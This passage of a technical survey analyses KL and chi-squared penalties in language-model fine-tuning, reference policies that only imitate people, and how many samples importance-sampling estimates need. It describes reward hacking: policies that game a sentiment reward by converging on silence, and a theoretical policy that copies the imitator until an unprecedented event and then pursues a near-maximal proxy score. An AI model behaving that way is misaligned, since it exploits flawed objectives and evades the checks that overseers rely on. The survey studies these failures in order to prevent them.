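| t^(−3), finite variance | 10⁸ | 0.0000038 | 10,000,000,000 |
| t^(−1.5), infinite variance | 10⁴ | 0.0059 | 1.0 |
| t^(−1.5), infinite variance | 10⁸ | 0.0000011 | 0.01 |

A policy can raise the average error by a large amount while its chi-squared divergence vanishes exactly when the error has infinite variance. If the variance is finite, the average error can rise by at most SD₀(e)·√χ², which vanishes with the divergence. If the variance is infinite and the error is nonnegative, we can construct such a policy by capping the error at a large value T and making the likelihood ratio increase linearly with the capped error. For any small chi-squared divergence, the average error then rises by at least √χ² times the capped error's standard deviation, which grows without limit as T increases. This construction works even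 at k = 2, where the threshold construction doesn't.

When errors have heavy tails but finite variance, the penalty determines whether an optimum exists. Suppose the error is independent of true reward and has a tail of t^(−3). Under a KL penalty, there is no optimum at any β. Under a chi-squared penalty strong enough to keep every ratio above zero, the optimum raises expected true reward by exactly Var₀(r)/β, and the tail affects only how much the proxy exaggerates that gain. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise found higher-order Rényi penalties steadier than KL in training experiments with artificially heavy-tailed proxies.

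## When the reference policy only imitates the trusted one

All the bounds so far measure distance from a policy that someone has reason to trust. In language-model fine-tuning, the trusted policy is usually the behaviour of people, such as those who wrote the example replies. The reference is usually a supervised fine-tuned model, which has only learned to predict what those people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that using the model in place of the people makes a KL penalty unreliable at preventing actions the people would never take.

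If developers have measured the imitator itself, the earlier bounds apply unchanged. The difficulty arises when nobody has measured a behaviour in the imitator and developers assume it is absent because people don't behave that way.

### What imitation training controls

Let τ be the trusted policy (here, the people being imitated), π₀ the imitator that serves as the reference, and π the trained policy. Training a model to predict people minimizes the average of −ln π₀ over the people's outputs. This average equals KL(τ‖π₀) plus a constant, so imitation training lowers KL(τ‖π₀). Fine-tuning then limits KL(π‖π₀). Neither step controls KL(π‖τ), the divergence that matters. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations alone don't determine KL(π‖τ) either, because it depends on the probability that a person would have taken each of the trained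 policy's actions.

KL(τ‖π₀) is large when the imitator misses things that people do, but it increases very little when the imitator does things that people never do. For example, if an imitator gives 0.5% of its probability to replies no person would write and otherwise matches people exactly, KL(τ‖π₀) is only 0.005 nats.

### KL has no triangle inequality

With ordinary distances, two points that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to show that KL divergence does not have this property. The trusted policy τ is a coin that never lands tails. The imitator π₀ and the trained policy π are coins that land tails with probability ε/2, where 0 < ε ≤ 1. Then KL(π‖π₀) is zero and KL(τ‖π₀) is below ε, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes lands tails and τ never does.

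Fine-tuning has changed nothing in this example, and a coin that lands tails 0.5% of the time may be harmless. But optimization can make the gap much larger. When ε is 0.01, a policy within 1 nat of the imitator can produce tails 30% of the time.

The problem also arises when the divergence is finite. Suppose people take some action one time in a billion and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. KL(τ‖π₀) is then about 0.001 nats, but a policy that always takes the action is 6.9 nats from the imitator and 20.7 nats from the people.

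KL does satisfy a weaker inequality, which *Shifted Composition III* (2024) derives from a similar result for Rényi divergences:

KL(π‖τ) ≤ 2 KL(π‖π₀) + D₂(π₀‖τ)

The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives a short proof. KL(π‖τ) equals KL(π‖π₀) + E_π[ln(π₀/τ)], and the formula bounds the second term by KL(π‖π₀) + ln E_π₀[π₀/τ], where the logarithm is D₂(π₀‖τ). But this divergence averages over the imitator's outputs, so it is large when the imitator gives extra probability to outputs people avoid. Imitation training doesn't control it, and in the coin example it is infinite.

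Total variation does obey the triangle inequality, and it is symmetric. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each part gives, for a true reward between 0 and 1,

J_τ − J ≤ √(KL(τ‖π₀)/2) + √(KL(π‖π₀)/2)

where J_τ is the trusted policy's expected true reward. With 0.005 nats of imitation error and 0.02 nats of fine-tuning, average reward is at most 0.15 below the people's. So close imitation does protect an average of bounded rewards. It gives much weaker protection against an outcome so bad that people keep its probability near zero.

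### How much more data helps

In the standard setting, more demonstrations reduce the stray probability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider n demonstrations and N candidate models, one of which is the true policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model that best predicts the demonstrations satisfies

Σ (√π₀ − √τ)² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n

If people never produce the outputs in some set A, those outputs alone contribute π₀(A) to the sum, so π₀(A) is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n. A policy that always produces outputs in A diverges from the imitator by at least ln(1/π₀(A)) nats. If ln(N/δ) is 50, a million demonstrations guarantee a divergence of at least 9.2 nats, and a billion guarantee at least 16.1. Each tenfold increase in data raises this guaranteed minimum by 2.3 nats.

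This guarantee assumes that the imitator faces situations from the same source as the demonstrations. Cohen and colleagues study what happens without that assumption.

### Simple behaviour after an unprecedented event

In this setting, an agent acts in a single unending episode. Trusted people choose its first k actions, and an imitator learns from them. The imitator is an idealized Bayesian predictor called Solomonoff induction. Its candidate models are all the computer programs that assign probabilities to the next action. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. After each action the people take, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that action. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' probabilities.

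The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For an event, K is the length of the shortest program that checks whether the event has happened. An event is unprecedented if it has never happened in the agent's life. One event the paper gives as an example is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

Theorem 1 says that after a simple unprecedented event E, some policy with a nearly maximal proxy score is close to the imitator. The proof modifies every program in the imitator's mixture:

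1. Take any program ν. Write a new program ν′ that runs ν until E happens and then switches to π*, a policy whose proxy score exceeds a target v just below the maximum.
2. The extra code has a length of at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits. Here U is the proxy's scoring rule, ξ is the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the search code. The search for π* uses the product vξ to decide when to stop.
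3. The starting weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no demonstration can change this ratio.
4. Together, the modified programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. After E, they all predict π*, so the imitator gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) of the probability that π* gives it.

The likelihood ratio of π* to the imitator can therefore never exceed 2^Δ, and

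KL(π*‖π₀) ≤ Δ ln 2 ≈ 0.69Δ nats

for the rest of the agent's life. (The published theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.) If Δ were 100 bits, the total would be 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. Because the proof caps the likelihood ratio, the same limit holds for every Rényi order. A stricter divergence with the same limit in nats would not rule out π*.

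Because k does not appear in Δ, more demonstrations increase the divergence needed for π* only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "the clock reaches step T", which is always unprecedented, and the fact that some very large numbers have short descriptions. For example, specifying m in 2^m takes about 5 bits when 2^m is around a million and 6 bits when it is around a trillion. This millionfold increase in data therefore adds about one bit, or 0.7 nats, compared with 13.8 nats in the bound from Foster and colleagues.

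The policy can also wait. By the chain rule, copying the imitator until E happens costs nothing, so the whole budget remains available afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that π* is harmful, citing earlier work which argues that nearly maximal scores on an imperfect objective tend to be bad for people. The size of Δ is unknown, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and depends on the programming language. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, far above the budgets in their experiment. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but Cohen and colleagues regard it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction, so they see its failure as a warning about increasingly capable imitators.

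Current neural networks can make the opposite error. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Rudner, Lu and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts at robotic control and found that the networks' predicted variance collapsed in states far from the demonstrations. For normal distributions, the KL divergence includes the squared gap between the means divided by twice the reference's variance. At a gap of 0.1, lowering the reference's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.001 raises this term from 0.5 to 5,000. The penalty then pulls the trained policy towards the reference's poor predictions and destabilizes training. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a reference whose variance grows in unfamiliar states, and the resulting policies performed much better. But the larger variance also lowers the penalty on unfamiliar actions where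 the demonstrations provide the least information about them, which is the weakness Theorem 1 relies on.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. They trained a policy to play the teacher in a chat. The Mixtral base model wrote the student's replies and was also the reference policy. After each student reply, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

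A fixed KL penalty per token proved hard to tune because either the reward outweighed it or the policy never started to improve. The researchers instead built a network that keeps the KL divergence over the whole episode within a budget and learns how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

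The policies drifted towards saying nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns leave room for more replies. The 20-nat policies used much of their budget in the first few turns to establish mutual silence, and continuing it then added almost no divergence. They also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted in more turns. The 10-nat policies didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but they used nearly all of it to move towards silence.

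GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one from the policy with less optimization:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat policies | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

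The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

The researchers then retrained the policies on 512-token episodes with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. Even though this average fell, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats. Once the policy has used the KL needed to switch to empty replies, it can keep giving them for the rest of a longer episode. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total KL rather than KL per token.

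It is less clear how much of the failure comes from imitation. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 episodes, even if the reference copies people perfectly. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student's "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy is more than 10 nats from human behaviour. But nobody measured the human rate, and the calculation assumes that nearly every transcript shows the silence. If only half did, the human rate would have to be below about one in two billion to show that the policy is more than 10 nats away.

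The experiment also leaves much of the theory untested. Silence is a simple behaviour, but not because it maximizes reward, so the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple remains unverified. The researchers did not vary the amount of imitation data or introduce an unprecedented event. They say that today's models and training methods are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

### Why total variation is a worse constraint

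Total variation has the advantage of obeying the triangle inequality, unlike KL, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it is worse than KL at preventing rare disasters, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Under a limit on total variation, an optimizer increases the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy. If any other action had gained probability, moving some of that gain to an optimal action would raise the proxy score without increasing total variation.

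In the first section's toy case, a total variation limit of 0.1 lets the optimizer raise the probability of the fabricated reply from 1% to 11%. If the reference never fabricated, the limit would still allow 10%, while any finite KL limit would keep it at zero. Total variation works well for bounding average reward because it doesn't depend on how rare an output was under the reference, but the same property makes it a poor safeguard here.

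### An imitator that asks for help

The paper proposes changing the reference to the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which is designed to underestimate the probability of each action. The imitator ranks its candidate models by their current weights and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models it keeps assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the human demonstrator to act.

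If the true trusted policy is among the top models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Every likelihood ratio measured against the imitator is then at least as large as the ratio measured against the trusted policy, so

KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖π₀)

A policy that stays within a KL budget relative to this imitator therefore stays within the same budget relative to the trusted policy. If α is below δ times the trusted policy's starting weight, the trusted policy stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

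However, disagreement between the top models increases the divergence that every action adds. If the lowest probabilities they assign to each action sum to 0.9 at some step, acting there adds at least 0.105 nats for any policy. A hundred such steps add more than 10 nats. The trained policy must therefore be able to stop and ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these requests become rarer over time, because the expected sum of the cubed request probabilities is finite.

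In a test set in a simulated travel agency, the imitator had to learn three clients' tastes in restaurants from about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. With equal starting weights, the theorem only limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help to about 10^50 here, so it doesn't explain why the imitator asked so rarely.

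The method is intractable for language models because it requires weights for an enormous class of models, which must include the people's true policy. An ensemble of neural networks might approximate the top models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

### Replies and later work

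In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that reward can take an AI further than imitation can, because a person can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to take the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance, and they aim for results that are "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

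*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a more practical way to use disagreement between models. Its algorithm takes k models, of which at least s should be safe, without needing to know which ones. It draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that reply, divided by the average over all k models. After R rejections, it gives no answer. The algorithm's probability of giving an unsafe reply is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models.

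If R is 100 and the safe models each fail once in a million replies, the combined system fails at most once in 10,000. The overlap Z is the sum, over all replies, of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to each one. The chance that the system gives no answer is (1 − Z)^R, which is 0.6% when Z is 0.05 and 90% when Z is 0.001. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

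The algorithm generates replies, but its consensus distribution could also serve as a reference for fine-tuning. This distribution gives each reply at most 1/Z times that reply's average probability under the safe models. The fine-tuned policy's KL divergence from that average is therefore at most its KL divergence from the consensus plus ln(1/Z), which is about 3 nats when Z is 0.05. Using the consensus helps against errors that only a few models make. If all the models learned from the same people and give a behaviour the same stray probability, the consensus doesn't remove that probability.

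*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) drops the KL penalty and lets an agent ask a mentor for help when a situation is unlike those it has seen. If what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, its average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of requests both approach zero over time, even when some mistakes are permanent. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, halving the bound on the average shortfall requires about four million times as many steps. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor, whose help can be expensive, and has the agent decline to act when an input is too unfamiliar.

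## Proofs of how many reference samples an estimate needs

The bounds so far allow for the worst possible true reward wherever nobody has measured it. A developer who has recorded the true reward of many reference outputs can instead reweight those records to estimate the trained policy's reward. The number of records needed grows roughly exponentially with the divergence, so even a large set of records is enough only for policies that stay fairly close to the reference.

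### The variance of a reweighted estimate

The importance-sampling estimate, which averages w r over the n records, is unbiased because the reference's probabilities cancel:

E_π₀[w r] = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y)) · r(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) = J

The sum covers only outputs that the reference can produce. If the trained policy earns reward on any others, the estimate leaves it out.

For independent records, the variance of the estimate is the variance of one weighted reward divided by n:

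Var = (E_π₀[w² r²] − J²)/n

If the reward lies between 0 and 1, E_π₀[w² r²] is at most E_π₀[w²], the second moment of the likelihood ratio, which equals 1 + χ². The root-mean-square error is therefore at most √((1 + χ²)/n). A constant reward of 1 is a useful test because the true value is known to be 1. In that case the estimate is the average weight, and its variance is exactly χ²/n.

### Effective sample size

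The effective sample size is the number of outputs drawn from the trained policy itself that would give an equally precise estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the usual approximation to a 1992 technical report:

effective sample size ≈ n/(1 + χ²), estimated from the records as (Σw)²/Σw²

For the toy policy, 1 + χ² is 5.28, so a thousand records count as about 189. This formula does not include the reward, but the precision of an estimate depends heavily on which outputs have value. The next table gives the exact figures for a thousand toy records, for each choice of valuable reply. The last column uses a variant called self-normalizing, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. Its figures hold for large samples.

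| Only reply with value | True reward after training | Equivalent direct samples, plain estimate | Equivalent direct samples, self-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.50 | 9,000 | 189 |
| Correct | 0.30 | 231 | 240 |
| Fabricated | 0.20 | 40 | 61 |

When only the vague reply has value, old records give a better estimate than new samples, because 90% of the records are vague and all of those have the same small weight. When only the fabricated reply has value, the estimate depends on about ten records. Elvira and colleagues list the formula's omission of the reward among its main defects, and note that its result can never exceed n, even when reweighting works better than direct sampling.

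The record-based formula gives n if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single record holds all the weight. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) give an example where the reference is a standard normal distribution and the trained policy is a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The most extreme of n records lies near √(2 ln n), and its weight is of order n^0.99. All n weights should add up to only about n, so a few records dominate the estimate.

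Other definitions of effective sample size use other orders of Rényi divergence. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes a family in which order 1 uses the entropy of the weights, order 2 is the usual formula, and order infinity is one divided by the largest record's share of the total weight. In a large toy sample, a thousand records would count as about 510 under order 1, 189 under order 2 and 50 under order infinity. Sanz-Alonso recommends the order-1 version when the chi-squared divergence is infinite, because the order-2 version then estimates a quantity that doesn't exist.

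### The exp(KL) theorem

Variance can exaggerate how many samples an estimate needs, because a few improbable samples with enormous weights can dominate the variance. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) instead asked how many samples are needed for the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability. They found that it takes about exp(KL) samples, provided that the log likelihood ratio stays close to its average over the trained policy's outputs.

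Suppose first that n = e^(KL + t) for some positive t. For a reward between 0 and 1, the average absolute error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 P_π(ln w > KL + t/2)

where P_π is a probability under the trained policy. The proof sets aside all outputs with weights above e^(KL + t/2). The variance from the remaining outputs is at most e^(KL + t/2)/n = e^(−t/2), so their typical error is at most e^(−t/4). The outputs set aside contribute at most their probability under π to the estimate on average, and the same amount to the true value, which gives the second term. (The published theorem has the square root of that probability, because it also covers unbounded rewards.)

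Now suppose that n = e^(KL − t). The average weight should be 1, but for any δ between 0 and 1 the chance that it reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P_π(ln w ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ)

By Markov's inequality, the chance that any of the n records has a weight above e^(KL − t/2) is at most e^(−t/2). Without such a record, the average weight includes only outputs that the trained policy seldom produces, and it is usually far below 1. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond exponential tilting*, a paper on estimating rare-event probabilities, that too small a sample therefore gives systematic underestimates. An underestimated failure rate makes the policy look safer than it is.

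The threshold is sharp on a logarithmic scale. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the reference makes N fifty-fifty choices and the trained policy makes the same choices with a different probability. KL grows in proportion to N, but the spread of ln w grows only as √N, so the uncertain range around the threshold narrows relative to KL. With 100 choices and a probability of 0.7, KL is 8.2 nats and exp(KL) is about 3,700, while the second moment of w is 2.8 million.

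The condition on the log ratio is essential. The policy from the second section raises a failure's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 15.5% with a KL divergence of 1 nat. Exp(KL) is 2.7, but a thousand reference records have a 90% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimated failure rate is zero. The theorem doesn't apply to this policy because none of its outputs has a log ratio near the average of 1.

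Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, work out the worst case when only the KL divergence is known. Estimating the average weight to within a fraction ε can then take about exp(c · KL/ε)/ε samples, where c is a constant. The ε appears in the exponent because a policy can put a share ε of its probability on outputs with ratios near e^(KL/ε) without exceeding the KL limit. Block and Shetty also prove that no finite number of samples guarantees any accuracy when only total variation is limited, because the trained policy may put probability on outputs that the reference never produces.

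### A shifted normal distribution

Suppose outputs are normally distributed numbers with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 under the reference and m under the trained policy. The likelihood ratio of x is exp(mx − m²/2), the KL divergence is m²/2, and the ratio's second moment under the reference is exp(m²).

| Shift m | KL | exp(KL) | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
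| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 4.47 | 10 | 22,000 | 485 million |

Ninety records are not enough for an accurate estimate at a shift of 3. On average, one record in 90 exceeds 2.29, but 76% of the trained policy's outputs do. The same comparison for larger samples shows how slowly the gap closes:

| Records | Value that one record exceeds on average | Trained policy's outputs above it |
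|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.29 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 46% |
| 8,100 | 3.67 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 4% |

The log ratio has a standard deviation of 3 here, which is large compared with its average of 4.5, so the shift from failing to accurate estimates is spread over a wide range of sample sizes. The theorem's error bound is also loose at this distance. It guarantees an average error of 0.1 with about 13 million records, while the variance calculation gives the same guarantee with only 810,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to get the best error bounds. exp(KL) is better understood as the scale below which estimates fail than as a target for data collection.

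At a divergence of 10 nats, the two criteria differ greatly. With a million records, the root-mean-square error of the average weight is 22, although the true value is 1. Most samples of that size would give an average somewhat below 1, and a very few would give an enormous average. This could be more acceptable to someone who needs a small error in nearly every sample than to someone who needs a small mean squared error.

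### When the two requirements agree

The second moment in the normal example is the square of exp(KL), and the same is true whenever the two policies can produce the same outputs and ln w is normally distributed over the trained policy's outputs. The average of 1/w over those outputs is then 1, which forces the variance of ln w to be twice the KL divergence and makes the second moment exactly exp(2KL). Long replies with many small, independent changes come close to this case. The 1,000 word choices in the third section, each shifted from 50–50 to 57–43, have a KL of 9.8 nats. Exp(KL) is about 19,000, and the second moment is about 270 million.

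At the other extreme, exp(KL) and the second moment are equal for a filtered reference. Li, Reimann and colleagues find that the KL and variance criteria nearly agree for a rare-event method whose log ratio has bounded variance. As the event becomes rarer, the sample sizes required under the two criteria grow at the same rate, and the KL sample size is at most 2/e, or 74%, of the variance sample size.

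Sanz-Alonso attributes the difference to which quantities the sample has to estimate well. The divergence of n weighted records from n equally weighted ones is greatest when one record has all the weight, which gives a KL of ln n and a chi-squared divergence of n − 1. If the divergence between the policies is larger than that, the records can't reproduce it. With fewer than about exp(KL) records, there is a probability of at least one half that either the average weight is too high or the estimate of the average log ratio is wrong. The corresponding chi-squared result concerns the average of the ratio itself. A reward between 0 and 1 never varies as widely as that ratio, so a sample that is too small to estimate the ratio can still be large enough to estimate the reward.

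Chi-squared gives no guidance when it is infinite. Li, Reimann and colleagues give the example of estimating how often a standard normal variable exceeds a threshold, using records with half its variance. The second moment is infinite for any threshold. At a threshold of 2, the relevant KL divergence, measured from the standard normal restricted to values above 2, is 6.3 nats, so exp(KL) is about 550. The theorem still applies, but the first term of its error bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Halving that term takes sixteen times as many records, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many.

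### The limit for 10,000 labelled records

Setting n equal to exp(KL) turns the theorem into a limit on divergence. For 10,000 labelled records, the limit is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A filter at that distance keeps one ten-thousandth of the reference's probability, so the records contain one of its outputs on average. An estimate that rests on one record is not worth much, and useful accuracy requires a smaller divergence:

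| Requirement with 10,000 records | Limit on order-2 divergence | Corresponding KL for a shifted normal |
|---|---|---|
| Second moment no larger than n | 9.2 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 | 4.6 nats | 2.3 nats |
| Root-mean-square error of at most 0.05 | 3.2 nats | 1.6 nats |

Ten times as many records would raise each order-2 limit by 2.3 nats. If each token adds 0.01 nats of KL, a reply's total KL reaches 2.3 nats after 230 tokens and 9.2 nats after about 920.

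These limits concern average reward. Estimating a rare failure's rate to within a given percentage is harder, and can take many records even if training did not change the policy. Elvira and colleagues give the example of two identical distributions, where every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n, but the relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence is that of the trained policy, restricted to the event, from the reference. For a single output that the reference produces once in 10,000 times, this divergence is 9.2 nats, whatever the trained policy does on other outputs.

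### A learning bound from order-2 Rényi divergence

A variance does not by itself give a guarantee at a stated confidence level. Cortes and colleagues derive one for a learner whose training examples come from one distribution and whose task comes from another. For a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and a largest likelihood ratio M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_π[ℓ] ≤ weighted average loss + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2(1 + χ²) ln(1/δ)/n)

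The factor 1 + χ² is the exponential of the order-2 Rényi divergence. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range. For the toy policy with a thousand records and 95% confidence, the two added terms are 0.04 and 0.18. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range, would add 0.86. The bound covers N candidate models at once if ln(1/δ) is replaced with ln(N/δ).

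The first added term requires a finite M, which rules out some very mild changes. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a blog post, gives the example of shifting a normal distribution by 0.05. The two curves are almost indistinguishable, and the second moment is 1.0025, but the ratio has no upper limit. Another theorem from Cortes and colleagues needs only a finite second moment, but the error shrinks roughly as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so reducing it tenfold takes about 460 times as many records instead of 100.

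They also prove that, under mild conditions, the largest error over the candidate models is at least √(χ²/(4n)) with some fixed positive probability, so a better proof could not remove chi-squared from the guarantee. For normal distributions, the second moment becomes infinite once the reference's standard deviation falls to 71% of the target's or less. In their simulations, learning succeeded fairly quickly at 75%, but at 30% the classifier was wrong almost half the time even after 5,000 examples.

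### Repairs and what they cost

Self-normalizing keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded rewards and gives the right answer for a constant reward. It is also the only option when the weights are known only up to a constant, as with the exact optimum of KL-regularized fine-tuning, whose normalizing constant Z is hard to compute. However, it introduces a bias, which usually shrinks in proportion to 1/n but can be substantial in small samples. If a toy sample contains no fabrications and the other two replies appear in their usual proportions, the plain estimate of true reward is 0.303 and the self-normalized one is 0.375, against a true value of 0.30. The self-normalized estimate is too high because the trained policy fabricates a fifth of the time, and dividing by the sum of the weights reassigns that fifth to the replies that did appear.

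Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the exp(KL) threshold still applies when the estimate is self-normalized. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) notes that earlier general guarantees for finite samples relied on assumptions about moments. Block and Shetty's guarantee does not require finite variance, but it does require good coverage of the trained policy's outputs, both unweighted and weighted by reward.

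Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap c with c. For a reward between 0 and 1, the variance is then at most c/n, however large chi-squared is. The estimate is now too low on average by

Σ max(0, π(y) − c π₀(y)) · r(y)

which is at most the trained policy's probability of outputs with weights above c. With a cap of 5 in the toy case, an estimate of how often the policy fabricates averages 0.05 when the true rate is 0.20. Clipping is therefore cautious when it is applied to a reward and the opposite when it is applied to a rate of harm. A developer can avoid the second problem by estimating the rate of harmless outputs instead and subtracting it from 1. In the simulations by Cortes and colleagues, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Averaging the weights within groups of similar size worked better.

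Doubly robust estimation adds a model q that predicts the true reward of any output:

estimate = E_π[q] + (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) (r(yᵢ) − q(yᵢ))

The first term is the model's average prediction for the trained policy's outputs, which a developer can compute by generating new outputs without labelling them. The second term uses the old records to correct the model's errors. The estimate is unbiased if the weights are exact and the model comes from separate data, however poor the model is. It is also unbiased if the weights are wrong but the model is right, because the correction then averages to zero. The method's name refers to these two ways of getting an unbiased estimate.

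The variance now depends on the model's errors instead of the rewards. With a thousand toy records, the plain estimate has a standard error of 0.030. A model that is off by 0.1 on the correct and fabricated replies, and exact on the vague one, reduces this to 0.007. But using the proxy reward as the model increases it to 0.126, because the proxy's only error is on the reply with the largest weight. If the records contain no fabrications, the correction is zero and the estimate equals the proxy's average of 0.70. A doubly robust estimate is only as accurate as the model's extrapolation where the reference has no coverage.

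### Why a sample can look healthy

Every diagnostic that uses only the reference's records can fail when a region is missing from them, because the missing region contributes no large weights. In a counterexample from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the reference chooses uniformly among N options, and the trained policy picks one of them slightly more than half the time and spreads the rest evenly. That option has a weight of about N/2, and every other option has a weight of ½. With a million options and 10,000 records, there is a 99% chance that the records don't include that option. The weights are then all equal, so the effective sample size is 10,000, its maximum, and the self-normalized estimate looks reliable even though it describes less than half of the policy's behaviour.

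The average weight would reveal the problem in this case, since it is ½ instead of 1. That check requires exact likelihood ratios, and it can't detect a smaller gap. If the missing outputs had a total probability of 2% under the trained policy, the average would be about 0.98, which is well within ordinary sampling error.

The estimated variance is no more reliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every pair of policies, at which the estimated variance will probably fall below that tolerance. The proof requires about 10^303 samples for a tolerance of 0.1, but the effect also appears in small samples. In their example of 100 choices, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at sample sizes where the true error was large. They suggest tracking the largest record's expected share of the total weight, which detected the problem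 in that example but fails in the counterexample. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) likewise notes that a low effective sample size signals a problem, but a high one does not prove that the estimate is accurate.

Sanz-Alonso published a table of chi-squared divergences for shifted normal distributions, estimated from 100 million random draws. For a shift of 3.5, the table gives a necessary sample size of around 10,000, but the exact divergence gives about 173,000. The estimate is probably too low because most of the second moment comes from values near 7, while the largest of 100 million draws from a standard normal is usually about 5.6.

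Language-model developers can avoid part of this problem by sampling from the trained policy as well. They can compute each new reply's likelihood ratio without labels, and the share of replies with ratios above n approximates how much of the policy's behaviour n reference records are likely to miss. Block and Shetty's sample-size results depend on the same share at different cut-offs. In the counterexample, about half of the new outputs would be the missing option. The developer still wouldn't know its true reward, but would know which output to label.

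## Tests on logged data: judging a new policy from an old policy's records

According to the sample-size theorems, reweighted records stop being useful once a new policy is more than a few nats from the old one. To check this on real systems, researchers also collect scores for the new policy's outputs and withhold them from the estimators until the end.

### Five policies and 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested 13 estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous language models. The reference policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, with an ordinary system prompt. Four other policies answered the same prompts:

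- a clone, which was the same model and prompt with a different random seed
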